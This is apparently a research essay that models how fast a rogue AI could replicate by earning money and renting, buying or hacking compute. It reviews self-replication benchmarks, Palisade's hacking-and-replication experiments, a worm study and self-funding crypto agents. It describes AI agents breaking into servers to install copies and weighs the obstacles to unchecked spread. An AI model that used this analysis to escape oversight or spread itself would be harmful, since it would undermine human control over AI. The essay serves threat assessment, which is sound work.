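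If the AI doesn't pay for the compute, any coins it mines are a gain. At $5 a day each, 1,000 hijacked H200s would earn enough to rent about 60 more. But the AI could instead use them to run copies of itself. If each GPU supported nine instances of a small model, as estimated earlier, those instances would earn more than mining if they each averaged more than about 2.3 cents an hour. Mining would make sense only for GPUs with no other paying work.

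## How quickly could it obtain more computers?

All three doubling-time formulas assume that more hardware is available whenever the AI can pay for it or break into it. For part of 2026, companies with plenty of money couldn't rent GPUs at short notice, and a rogue AI would have had the same trouble. Stealing compute avoids the rental shortage, but few computers on the internet are both badly defended and able to run a useful model.

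### How many GPUs are there to rent?

The world has millions of AI chips. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* puts Nvidia's data-centre revenue at $75.2 billion in one quarter. At $50,000 per GPU, roughly what an H200 costs with its share of a server, that would buy about 1.5 million GPUs. This estimate is rough because chip prices differ and some of the revenue comes from networking equipment.

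Hardly any of this stock is available to a new customer at short notice, because the owners use it themselves or lease it out for a year or more. On-demand capacity, which customers rent by the hour, was sold out for every type of GPU in early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, and existing customers kept it even as prices rose.

There seems to be no public count of the GPUs available to rent at short notice. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) describes a sample of advertised H100 prices with only 36 listings from 34 providers in mid-October. SMM's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026) reports larger Chinese offers, of 64 and 256 servers with eight H200s each (512 and 2,048 GPUs), but both were on five-year contracts.

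If the world has 5 million suitable GPUs and 1% of them are on the short-notice market, that market has roughly 50,000 GPUs, including those other customers are already renting. The true number could easily be ten times higher or lower, and in a month when everything is sold out, almost none are free.

### Waiting lists and deposits

A shortage can make buyers wait rather than pay more. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand capacity as sold out from February to April 2026, yet the composite price was $2.82 an hour in January and $2.80 in March. A third-party summary of SemiAnalysis' April article says customers had already booked new installations of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200, through the third quarter, so a buyer who asked in April could have waited six months.

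If the AI's money sits idle during the wait, the wait becomes part of the reinvestment cycle L. With a revenue ratio m of 1.5 and a 30-day cycle, the doubling time is 51 days. Adding a 30-day wait raises it to 103 days, and adding a 180-day wait instead raises it to 359. An AI that could reserve servers in advance without paying would avoid most of this delay.

It could also sign a longer contract, which is easier to get but ties up more money. The SemiAnalysis price table assumes a prepayment of 25% for terms of a year or more. Take an instance that costs $100 a day in rent and earns $150. A quarter of the year's rent is $9,125, due at the start, and the AI then pays $75 a day. If customers pay after 30 days, the AI needs $11,375 to start the instance instead of $3,000. Its doubling time rises from 51 days to about 140, although the total rent is the same. (This is the growth rate at which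 income from the older instances exactly covers the bills for all of them and the prepayments on new ones.)

Lease terms in China are stricter. The five-year H200 lease SMM describes requires a deposit of two months' rent and another two months' rent in advance. A one-year H100 lease cost about 15% more per month than four- or five-year leases had in August, although SMM cautions that the terms are not directly comparable. A long lease is also risky for a business whose profit may not last. A rogue AI could stop paying, but it would lose the servers and the deposit.

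### What the shortage did to prices

The price of one-year H100 contracts rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz later found, using data from Ornn, that H200 rents had risen by 160% since January and H100 rents by 35%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) attributes different figures to the same firm, 143% for the H200 and 54% for the H100. It also reports that H100 and B200 rents fell to about 23% below their January level in the first quarter before recovering in the spring.

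The AI in the running example earns $100 a day, pays $60 for GPUs and $20 for everything else, and doubles in 93 days. Even the lower figure for each chip's price rise would have ended that growth. A 35% rise increases its GPU bill to $81 and lowers m to 0.99. A 143% rise increases the bill to $146 and lowers m to 0.60, and the AI's funds then halve every 41 days. It would need to raise its own prices or move to cheaper chips.

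It is unclear whether the shortage will last. 고's *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박* reports that an executive at the GPU rental company Nebius said in October that he expected the company to sell all of its 2027 capacity, though he has an interest in customers believing this. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply later in the autumn. If the oversupply continues, a rogue AI could get servers sooner and for less money.

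### When its own demand raises the rent

A rogue AI can rent a few GPUs at the current market price, but renting a large number would push the price up. The number of GPUs is fixed in the short run, so the AI can rent more only if other customers rent fewer, and the price has to rise until they do.

How much the rental price rises depends on how readily those customers give up their GPUs. If they cut their use by 1% for each 1% rise in price, an AI that takes about 5% of the market raises the price by 5%. If they cut their use by only 0.2%, the AI causes the same rise by taking about 1% of the market. The second case seems closer to early 2026, when customers kept the GPUs they had. The table shows the number of instances at which the rental price would rise by 5%, assuming as before that a full eight-GPU server supports 18 instances.

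| GPUs on the short-notice market | Others cut use by 1% per 1% price rise | Others cut use by 0.2% per 1% price rise |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 560 instances | 110 instances |
| 50,000 | 5,600 instances | 1,100 instances |
| 500,000 | 56,000 instances | 11,000 instances |

For the AI in the running example, a 5% rise in GPU rents lowers m from 1.25 to 1.20 and lengthens the doubling time from 93 days to 112. Its growth stops when rents have risen by a third. By then it would have between 6% and 25% of the market, or 6,300 to 28,000 instances if the market has 50,000 GPUs. The 100,000 instances in Ånestrand's scenario would need about 44,000 of those 50,000 GPUs.

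The limit is higher for small models. If each GPU ran nine instances, as in the earlier example of a 27-billion-parameter model, every count in the table would be four times as high. Providers would also install more GPUs if rents stayed high, though that takes months. An AI that starts with one full server and doubles every 51 days would need about 14 months to reach 5,600 instances, so providers would have some time to add GPUs. An AI that doubled every week would get there in two months, too soon for providers to add many.

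### Would anyone rent to it?

To rent a server, the AI needs an account with a provider, which may require an identity check. *RepliBench* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested the steps of self-replication separately. Its 20 families of tasks cover obtaining model weights, money, and compute; installing copies; and keeping them running. The institute simulated outside services where it could.

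The models did well at navigating cloud providers' websites, choosing servers of the right size and making cryptocurrency payments. They failed completely at the customer identity check and had trouble installing copies that kept running reliably. The best model in *RepliBench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, or on 9 of 20 with the hardest versions of the tasks.

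The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a score of 50% requires a success rate of only 6.7% per attempt. That rate may be enough for opening an account, which the AI has to do only once, provided the company lets it try again. But it is much too low for tasks that every new copy must do.

AISI found that the best model's success rate on 11 of the 20 evaluations rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in the summer of 2025, when two models reached that level. Models were still better at obtaining compute and money than at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. The 60% covers the whole group of tasks, so it doesn't show whether these two models could pass the identity check. AISI had expected newer models to do substantially better on that check.

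AISI thought that the models of 2025 were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, and warned in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate itself. As of late October 2026, AISI's blog listed no newer post about the benchmark, so these results are more than a year old and probably understate what current models can do.

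An AI that couldn't pass the checks would have to rent from companies that don't require them. Such companies do exist, as EternalSeedBox's purchase of servers with Bitcoin shows, but they have fewer GPUs. If they had a tenth of the short-notice market, the AI would start to push up its own rent at a tenth of the size it otherwise would.

### Buying takes longer

Buyers have to wait too. According to IntuitionLabs, the delivery time for Nvidia's Blackwell PRO GPUs had stretched to three to seven months by early 2026. The bought-hardware formula assumes that a machine arrives as soon as the AI pays for it. With a delay of D days between payment and first use, the machines that arrive today are the ones that a smaller fleet paid for D days ago. The growth rate g is then the solution of:

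**g = (yearly net income / purchase price) × e^(−g × D)**

with D in years if g is a yearly rate. The doubling time is still ln 2 / g. For the $30,000 machine that nets $50 a day, it rises from 416 days to 474 with a three-month delay and to 544 with a seven-month delay.

Delivery delays slow growth more when the hardware is more profitable. If a machine pays for itself in six months, the AI could double its fleet in 127 days with instant delivery. With a seven-month delay, the doubling time is 235 days, because each machine takes longer to arrive than to earn back its price.

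Somebody then has to unpack and install the machine and connect it to power and a network. If that took a month, it would add another 16 to 18 days to the doubling time in the first example. A rogue AI would have to hire people or a hosting company to do this, which means more contracts and identity checks.

Faster delivery costs extra. SMM found Chinese sellers asking 14.1 million yuan for a high-end server with later delivery and up to 18 million for one in stock, a difference of 28%. SMM warns that the machines differ and that no sales confirmed the prices. If the AI paid 28% more for the $30,000 machine to get it at once, the doubling time would be 532 days, only 12 days shorter than if it waited seven months.

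### Breaking into computers

In May 2026, Palisade Research measured how quickly an AI could spread by taking over computers. Its paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, covers more than 1,000 runs. In each successful run, an agent broke into a server, installed a language model there, and checked that the model answered. The researchers had deliberately given each server one easily exploited flaw and no defences, and the agent knew which server to attack.

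| Model running the agent | Model it installed | Success rate, excluding refusals | Success rate, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% | 14% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 13% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
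| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0% | 0% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own proprietary weights, so they installed an open-weight model instead. The 81% is Opus 4.6's success rate at installing Qwen, and the experiment produced no copies of Opus. The rates without refusals are probably the right ones to use for a rogue AI that wants to grow.

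Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. In one run on servers in four countries, Qwen3.6-27B made three copies in a row, each installed by the one before, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The speed depends partly on the internet connection. The files for Qwen3.5-122B total about 119 GB and take 16 minutes to send at a gigabit per second, or more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits per second.

#### The 53-minute doubling time

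Palisade's simulator extends these results to a growing population. Using the results for Opus, the simulated population reaches 13,000 copies in 12 hours, according to The Decoder, which implies the 53-minute doubling time. The formula for stolen compute gives a similar total if every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes and 81% of attempts succeed. The population then multiplies by 1.81 each round and reaches about 13,300 copies after 16 rounds. The 45-minute interval was chosen here to fit the total, but it is the middle of the measured range.

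Palisade calls the simulator's result an upper limit because a real AI would have to find vulnerable machines with powerful enough GPUs, and proper defences would stop most of its attempts immediately.

The figure of 13,000 also seems too high because it assumes every copy is as good at breaking in as Opus 4.6, but the copies are Qwen3.5-122B. At Qwen3.5-122B's own success rate of 19%, the same 16 rounds would produce 16 copies, and the population would double every three hours. Qwen3.6-27B, at 33%, would reach 96 copies. Success rates also fell further along the chain. Copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs against the second server and 6% against the third, which had different flaws.

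These objections may not hold for long. Opus went from 6% to 81% in three releases over nine months, and an open-weight model as good as Opus 4.6 could copy itself at that rate. However, better models would not increase the number of GPUs available to steal.

#### Running out of machines

In the experiment, Qwen3.5-122B ran on two H100s and the smaller Qwen models ran on one A100. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* says that only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have suitable GPUs, and that finding vulnerable ones is probably the main bottleneck. Fewer servers could run a more capable model. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*) that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate itself because it needs too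 much hardware. Other experts thought that moving such large model files around a monitored company network would attract attention.

Searching for suitable servers takes time even if nobody notices. Suppose that one reachable server in a thousand is suitable and that a copy needs a minute to check each one. Each copy would then spend about 17 hours searching before every 45-minute attempt, and at an 81% success rate the population would double every 20 hours instead of every 53 minutes. As the AI took over suitable servers, finding the remaining ones would take longer.

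A second experiment in 2026 had a limited supply of targets. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released a self-copying agent on an isolated network of 33 machines, which they had also made vulnerable. In 15 week-long runs, it spread to an average of 20.4 machines and reached as far as the seventh generation of copies. From one starting machine, that is an average doubling time of about 38 hours, although growth may have been faster early in the week. Compute grew more slowly than the number of machines, because only those with a GPU could run the model. Copies on the others had to send their queries to a machine with a GPU.

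If the supply of suitable machines is limited, even the simulator's growth rate can't last long. An AI that doubled every 53 minutes would run out of machines in under nine hours if 1,000 were vulnerable, and in under 15 hours if 100,000 were. A hundredfold error in the estimated number of vulnerable machines therefore changes that time by only about six hours, though it changes the final population a hundredfold.

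After that, the AI could grow only as fast as new vulnerable machines appeared. If it had 1,000 machines and ten more became available each day, the next doubling would take 100 days. It would also lose machines whose owners discovered the break-in, even if they never learned that an AI was responsible. Palisade cites a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder. If the AI lost half of its machines every 10 days and gained ten new ones a day, it would go from 1,000 machines to about 140.

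## Has anything grown this way in practice?

No publicly documented AI agent has yet used its own earnings from work to pay for a growing number of copies of itself. Since late 2024, several projects have built agents meant to cover their own costs, and some of these agents did make copies. Their money came mostly from cryptocurrency speculators or from the people who launched them. None of them was a rogue AI, because their makers could switch them off. But the makers wanted them to survive, so these projects are the closest thing to a test of unhindered growth so far.

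### Spore.fun

Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which supplies computing to cryptocurrency projects, launched Spore.fun on 25 December 2024. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studied it using the agents' posts, public transaction records and interviews with its developers.

Each agent was a program built on a language model, with its own cryptocurrency wallet and account on the social network X. It issued a token, a small cryptocurrency of its own, and promoted it on X. Traders bought the token, and the agent used the proceeds to rent hardware. If the token's total valuation reached $500,000, the agent could reproduce by creating a wallet and a new token for a child agent and copying its own settings to it, with some random changes. An agent that missed the target within a set period, such as 14 days, was supposed to shut itself down.

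The $500,000 was a token's valuation, not money the agent had. A token's valuation is its latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, so a few buyers paying a higher price can raise it by much more than they spend. In May 2025 the original agent's token was valued at $1.1 million, while the agent's wallet held about $114,000.

The original agent had two children, named Adam and Eve. The third generation had six members, the fourth had four, and the fifth had one. The average number of children per agent therefore rose from two to three, then fell to two-thirds and then a quarter. By 18 May 2025, after almost five months and 13 descendants, only the original agent was still alive.

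Competing automated traders, called snipers, caused some of the trouble. They watched the wallets that paid for new launches and bought each child's token the moment it appeared, which left little for ordinary buyers. The developers wrote a patch that spread the money over seven possible launches and kept the one that snipers had affected least. Legitimate buyers complained, so the developers wrote another patch, which withheld the token's address until early trading looked normal. Recognising a failing strategy and replacing it is one of the four abilities in METR's definition of autonomous replication, and here people did much of that work.

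Hu and Rong describe no paid work by the agents. The agents' income depended on traders' enthusiasm, which Hu and Rong consider a stronger influence on survival than the agents' own settings. One developer recalled that the market was "so hot" that money poured into Adam's and Eve's tokens almost as soon as they existed. An earlier agent, Terminal of Truths, had also benefited from attention. It obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and a token associated with it briefly reached a valuation of $1 billion.

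A rogue AI could raise starting money this way, perhaps a lot of it. But the rented-compute formula holds only if income grows with the number of instances, and there is little reason to think that doubling the agents would double the speculation. Buyers also lose money, which makes them harder to find next time. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence of Autonomous* describes a survey of more than 1,900 AI-agent projects in cryptocurrency. Token holders had collectively lost $191.7 million, and most platforms showed no clear evidence that their agents traded autonomously.

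### Conway's Automaton

In February 2026, the engineer Sigil Wen announced a more direct attempt: Conway Research's *Automaton*, free software for running an agent that has to earn enough to cover its running costs. When started, the agent creates a cryptocurrency wallet and reads an opening instruction from its creator. It then repeatedly decides what to do, does it and looks at the result. It pays Conway Cloud, Wen's own service, for a server and the use of models such as Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. Conway Cloud doesn't require a human account, and the agent pays in stablecoins (cryptocurrencies whose value is tied to an ordinary currency).

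As its balance falls, the agent moves to a cheaper model, checks for work less often and drops tasks it can do without. When the balance is lower still, it uses the model as little as possible and looks for any source of income. It stops when the balance reaches zero. If it does well, it can rent another server, put money in a wallet for a child agent, write the child's opening instruction and start it.

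These conditions are mostly easier than those a rogue AI would face. Conway Cloud doesn't require the identity check that every model failed in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. The agent also doesn't need to obtain or move any weights, because a child calls the same companies' models over the internet. The conditions are harder in one respect, because the software contains rules against theft, fraud and spam. Automaton therefore tests only honest work.

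Wen announced on his website that the first automaton was running and earning money, and would reproduce when it succeeded, according to Banyan Hill's *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines*. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), he said that thousands of automatons were checking for software updates. He also said that they used up $1,000 of server credit within minutes, and that he had run his own credit cards to their limits to keep up. He was vague about which automatons made money, and argued that an agent with a profitable method would keep quiet about it, as a human trader would.

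Those figures, if accurate, measure how much computing the agents used but don't show that they paid for it with money they had earned. An automaton's creator can top up its balance with a single command, so an agent can survive for a long time without covering its costs. Christopher (2026), in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, noted three days after the launch that nobody had verified whether Conway Cloud worked at any meaningful scale. No audited record of the automatons' income, lifespans or self-financed copies appears to be public.

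Counts of registered agents are not a reliable measure of growth. Each automaton registers itself under a blockchain identity standard called ERC-8004. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* examined 34,019 agents registered under that standard and classed 32,865 as inactive. Some of these may have been working without leaving a trace on the blockchain, but many came from bulk registrations.

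### What individual agents earned

The existing accounts are short and unaudited, and most report that the agents did badly. *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*, by vmxd, describes a user's 14-day run of unnamed software whose pitch closely matches Automaton's. The agent spent the two weeks writing sales material, although it had no customers, and one of its goals was to create "live proposal batch #265". It completed 276 goals, spent $39.26 on inference and earned nothing.

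Another agent, which did not use Conway, ran for 79 days on a budget of $30 a day. It spent $2,370 and earned $50, all from one job in the second week, according to its own account, *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* (samiopenlife). Its revenue ratio m was therefore 0.02. Two publishing platforms banned or suspended its accounts, and a marketplace for AI agents rejected all of its bids. These were ordinary obstacles, since nobody was trying to track the agent down.

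On build or die, a platform much like Automaton, agents stop when their deposit runs out. Its maker, Raven, reported in *build or die* that 13 of the first 23 agents had died. One built 35 browser games to try to earn income, and another spent $11 a day on Claude Sonnet and lasted less than a week. By May 2026, the platform's *The Graveyard* listed 66 dead agents, including one that had woken 950 times without receiving a customer request. Users had switched some of the others off early, so fewer than 66 ran out of money. The platform also claims in *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* that many of its agents earn money, but that could be true of agents that earn a few cents and still die.

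Other reports describe more successful agents. Qu and colleagues cite one that published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. SOURCE // LABS's *96 Hours of Autonomous Bounty Hunting* claims that an agent earned $800 in four days by fixing open-source software for rewards. At the $0.30 to $14 an hour estimated earlier for an agent's work, 96 hours would cost between $29 and $1,344, so m could have been between 0.6 and 28. The claim is unverified, and the agent used its owner's established GitHub account, which a rogue AI would not have.

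#### Few buyers

In *Can an AI agent pay for itself?*, a developer describes an agent that did good work but had trouble making money. It entered 50 bounties, in which a client offers a reward for the best solution. None of its entries was rejected, and it came first twice, once against 128 people. All of its income came from bounties, and it never sold anything directly.

A second copy would not have doubled that income. If both copies entered the same contest, they would compete for one prize, and each contest they lost would cost twice as much.

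The same developer measured the market in which agents are supposed to sell to each other. The market uses x402, a system that lets a program pay for an online service automatically. On 21 August 2026, the x402 registry had 15,155 listings with combined sales of about $32,000 in 30 days. A single service selling gift cards took in 68% of that, and the median listing made two cents a month. At the $1.55 an hour estimated earlier for an instance on a full server, the registry's sales would pay for the hardware of about 29 instances, or about nine without the gift cards.

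This count is more informative than the individual stories because it doesn't depend on agents reporting their own success. A population of agents that supported itself by selling services through x402 could not currently be large. Wen may still be right that profitable agents keep quiet, and an agent could be earning well elsewhere, such as on prediction markets.

Most of these agents had small budgets and ran on hobbyist software, and newer models would probably do better, so the failures are weak evidence about what a well-funded agent with a leading model could earn in late 2026. They are better evidence about where the difficulty lies, because the agents could pay bills and start servers but had trouble finding customers.

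### Copies without earnings

An agent with savings can multiply quickly for a while even if it earns nothing. Tiphis's *Surviving as an AI Agent*, apparently written by the agent it describes, reports an extreme case in which the agent started 371 child agents to do short jobs over more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud. Ignoring deaths, that is a doubling time of about 27 hours (from one agent to 372 in 230 hours). But all 371 child agents were dead by the time of writing, and the parent had about $7.61 left.

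EternalSeedBox, the self-copying server software, shows the same effect more clearly. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* measured its growth in a simulation that used the real program but replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server marketplace. In the first test, the original server received €10,000 and no further payments. It and its descendants grew to 33 servers within 25 days, doubling about every five days at an m of zero. The copying then stopped, and the servers expired between day 49 and day 153.

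The budget determined how much computing the fleet could buy, and copying only changed how fast it spent the money. A server cost €98 for 30 days, so €10,000 could buy about 102 server-months. The fleet's 33 servers lasted about three months each, which used about 99 of those server-months.

In a second test, the simulation paid the servers regularly. The designers set the income at ten times the rent, partly because about half of the payments got lost. This fleet reached about 70 servers in 60 days, doubling about every 10 days. The designers then paused the income whenever the fleet reached 60 servers, because the computer running the simulation couldn't handle many more. Over 510 days, the fleet added 268 servers and lost 190. The test shows that the software can turn surplus income into more servers, but the designers assumed the surplus.

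An early doubling time for a real rogue AI would need the same scrutiny. If the AI started with $1 million that it had stolen or received from a supporter, its first few doublings would show how fast it could rent servers. Its growth would reflect its revenue ratio only once that money ran low.

### Anthropic's growth as a comparison

Some legal businesses have doubled within weeks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put its annualised revenue (its current rate of sales projected over a full year) at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion on 12 February 2026 and more than $30 billion on 6 April. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that the figure had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

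| Period | Annualised revenue | Length | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 to 12 February 2026 | $9 billion to $14 billion | 43 days | 67 days |
| 12 February to 6 April | $14 billion to $30 billion | 53 days | 48 days |
| 6 April to end of July | $30 billion to $65 billion | 116 days | 104 days |
| Whole period | $9 billion to $65 billion | 212 days | 74 days |

If revenue had kept doubling every 48 days, as it did in the spring, it would have reached about $160 billion by the end of July, far above the actual figure.

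To match these rates from its own earnings, a rogue AI with a 30-day reinvestment cycle would need an m of about 1.54 for a doubling every 48 days, or 1.32 for one every 74 days. Anthropic didn't have to meet that condition, because a company with investors can pay for computers before money comes in from customers, keep growing while its costs exceed its revenue, and sign long contracts with customers and hardware suppliers. Anthropic was also selling one of the best models available.

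Anthropic's compute also did not necessarily double along with its revenue. A company can earn more from each chip by raising prices or leaving fewer chips idle. Anthropic would have needed a rapidly growing share of the world's AI chips to double its compute every 74 days.

A rogue AI could grow faster than Anthropic, because small businesses can grow much faster than large ones. To double its revenue between February and April, Anthropic had to add $16 billion a year in sales, while an agent with one client only has to find a second who pays as much.

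An AI with one full server, running 18 instances that each earn $3 an hour, would take in about $473,000 a year. Its revenue would have to double 14 times to reach the $9 billion a year at which Anthropic began 2026. At one doubling every 74 days, that would take almost three years.

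## Which assumptions move the answer from weeks to years?

The evidence so far combines into four cases. In three of them, the doubling time ranges from 12 days to almost a year, and in the fourth the AI shrinks. The cases differ mainly in the revenue ratio m and the reinvestment cycle L.

| Case | m | L | Source of compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.5 | 7 days | Bought tokens, or rented servers with no wait | Doubles every 12 days |
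| Middle | 1.5 | 30 days | Rented servers | Doubles every 51 days |
| Slow | 1.06 | 30 days | Bought tokens or rented servers | Doubles every 340 days |
| Shrinking | 0.67 | 25 days | Rented servers | Halves every 43 days |

The shrinking case is the closest to a test on real jobs. It combines the 25-day cycle of a slow Upwork job with the higher estimate of Fable 5's m on the Remote Labor Index, which assumes that the agent spent its full budget on every project. With those numbers, ten instances would shrink to one in under five months.

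The slow case uses the ratio from the simulated search for flawed smart contracts, although that ratio depends on only two flaws and the search can't expand much. The estimates of m under competition were similarly low, from 1.005 with no cost advantage over legal firms to 1.12 with a 10% advantage. So the slow case is a reasonable guess for an AI selling what many others sell.

The middle case assumes an m of 1.5, which no test has produced. At that ratio, an AI would grow about as fast as Anthropic did in the spring, which is a lot to expect from a business without investors or a legal identity. The fast case assumes the same profit margin, but customers pay in advance or on delivery, as some of Claudius's customers did in Project Vend. An AI running a leaked, unreleased model might have an m of 3 for a while, and with a 7-day cycle it would double every 4.4 days.

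### A few cents on the dollar

The next table varies m and L separately.

| m | L = 2 days | L = 7 days | L = 30 days | L = 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 days | 4.4 days | 19 days | 38 days |
| 2 | 2 days | 7 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| 1.5 | 3.4 days | 12 days | 51 days | 103 days |
| 1.1 | 15 days | 51 days | 218 days | 436 days |
| 1.02 | 70 days | 245 days | 1,050 days | 2,100 days |
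| 0.9 | Halves in 13 days | Halves in 46 days | Halves in 197 days | Halves in 395 days |

A 1% change in L always changes the doubling time by 1%. A 1% change in m has a larger effect the closer the AI is to breaking even. It changes the doubling time by roughly 1/ln m percent, which is 2.5% at m = 1.5, about 10% at 1.1 and about 50% at 1.02. As m approaches 1, the doubling time grows without limit. Small percentage changes in m and L have equal effects when m is about 2.72, and above that L has the larger effect.

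A difference of 55 cents an hour in running costs can decide whether an agent's funds grow or shrink. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that earned about $200 in a week from blog posts, and they also mention a system that costs about a dollar an hour to run. If the blogging agent had run all week at that price, it would have spent $168, for an m of 1.19 and a doubling time of 119 days with a 30-day cycle. At $1.55 an hour, the earlier estimate for an instance on a full server, it would have spent $260, and its funds would have halved every 79 days.

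### Why the cycle deserves as much attention as profit

Ord argues that models of AI progress have neglected the generation time, which for a rogue AI is L. In the table above, an AI with an m of 1.1 and a 7-day cycle and an AI with an m of 1.5 and a 30-day cycle both double in 51 days. If costs rise by 10%, the first, which has the thinner margin, stops growing, while the second takes 67 days to double.

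Shortening the cycle can also reduce the doubling time more than a large increase in profit would. With m at 1.5, cutting L from 30 days to 7 reduces the doubling time from 51 days to 12. To get the same result with a 30-day cycle, the AI would have to raise m to 5.7.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero for AI that helps design its successors. If they reach a minimum and each loop multiplies capability by the same factor, growth becomes an ordinary exponential. For a rogue AI doing paid work, other people determine much of the minimum cycle time. In the 25-day Upwork cycle, an AI that did the work instantly and spent the money at once would still wait 19 days for the client's review and the platform's hold. At m = 1.5, its doubling time would fall only from 43 days to 32. Greater ability would help it more by raising m, or by attracting customers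 willing to pay sooner.

Epidemic growth has the same structure, since it depends on the reproduction number (how many new infections each infection causes) and the generation time (the time between successive infections). EleutherAI, an AI research group, has called for estimates of the reproduction numbers of uncooperative AI behaviour, including behaviour that spreads by autonomous replication. Its own model covers a different process, in which AI systems influence the training of later ones. In the model's central case, uncooperative behaviour settles at about 25% of AI labour, but the share stays just under 10% if uncooperative systems propagate about 30% less effectively than cooperative ones. Even a well-measured reproduction number would not be enough to calculate the speed of growth, because a rogue AI with an m of 1.5 could have a doubling time of 12 days or 51 days, depending on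 the generation time.

### Ordinary losses

Even if nobody is looking for the AI, it can lose money when a client reverses a payment, a platform closes an account with money in it, or a server never starts. If the AI loses a share q of its revenue in each cycle, its funds are multiplied by m × (1 − q) per cycle instead of m. At m = 1.5, losing 10% lengthens the doubling time from 51 days to 69, and losing a third stops growth. At m = 3, losing 10% adds only two days, but at m = 1.1 the same loss makes the AI's funds shrink.

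EternalSeedBox, the self-copying server software, has rules for limiting such losses. According to *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, a node with less than two days of rent left sends its remaining Bitcoin to the richest known node, since the money is lost if the lease expires first. A node also abandons an attempt to start a copy after two hours, even if it has already paid for the server.

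Losses that hit every copy at once do more damage than the same losses spread out. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model AI instances that can fail together because they share weights and infrastructure. When risk is shared this way, natural selection favours the behaviour with the highest compounded growth over many generations, which may not be the one with the highest average return.

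Suppose each 30-day cycle has a 90% chance of multiplying an instance's funds by 1.5 and a 10% chance of multiplying them by 0.2. If failures strike instances independently, a large population's total funds grow by a factor of 1.37 per cycle on average and double every 66 days. If each failure strikes all the instances together, the long-run doubling time is 102 days. The average return per cycle is the same in both cases, but after a shared failure the whole population has to rebuild from a fifth of its funds.

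A shared failure can wipe out the whole population. If the AI kept all its money in one account, with a 5% chance of losing it each cycle, it would have only a 42% chance of lasting the 17 cycles needed for ten doublings at m = 1.5. EternalSeedBox has a similar weakness because each node checks the same code repository every minute and installs whatever it finds, so one faulty update could stop the whole fleet. Lo and Zhao point out that people do much of the work to restore AI systems after a shared failure. A rogue AI would have to do that work itself.

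### Money that doesn't go into growth

If the AI reinvests only 80% of its revenue, an m of 1.5 falls to an effective 1.2, and the doubling time rises from 51 days to 114. Two-thirds of the revenue covers costs, so the 20% that isn't reinvested is 60% of the profit. Growth stops when the reinvested share falls to 1/m, which is 67% for an m of 1.5 and 91% for an m of 1.1.

A levy on profit slows growth less. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which each copy sends part of its surplus to its developer once its balance passes a threshold. If the share were 20% of profit, the doubling time in the middle case would be 62 days, and no levy below 100% could stop growth. They expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear before fully independent ones, because the developer has a reason to build them. Early populations may therefore grow more slowly than in the full-reinvestment estimates.

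The AI may also want savings. EternalSeedBox's default rule lets a node create a copy only if the node would still have enough money to run for 90 days afterwards. If an AI kept a reserve of R days' running costs for every instance, its number of instances would grow in each cycle by a factor of:

**1 + (m − 1) × L / (L + R)**

Only L days' worth of money out of every L + R earns anything. With the middle case's inputs and a 90-day reserve, the factor is 1.125 and the doubling time is 177 days, more than three times as long as without a reserve.

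EternalSeedBox's designers tested how caution affected reproduction and survival. Each copy inherited its parent's level of caution with a small random change. The most cautious nodes had to keep 114 days of running costs in reserve, and the least cautious 81. While nodes were receiving income, the less cautious half reproduced about 50% faster. When income paused, the more cautious half died slightly more often, although the designers had expected it to survive better. The nodes' income was ten times their rent, so the result may not hold for an AI close to breaking even. But it suggests that a population that starts out cautious could drift towards spending everything, and so towards the faster doubling times.

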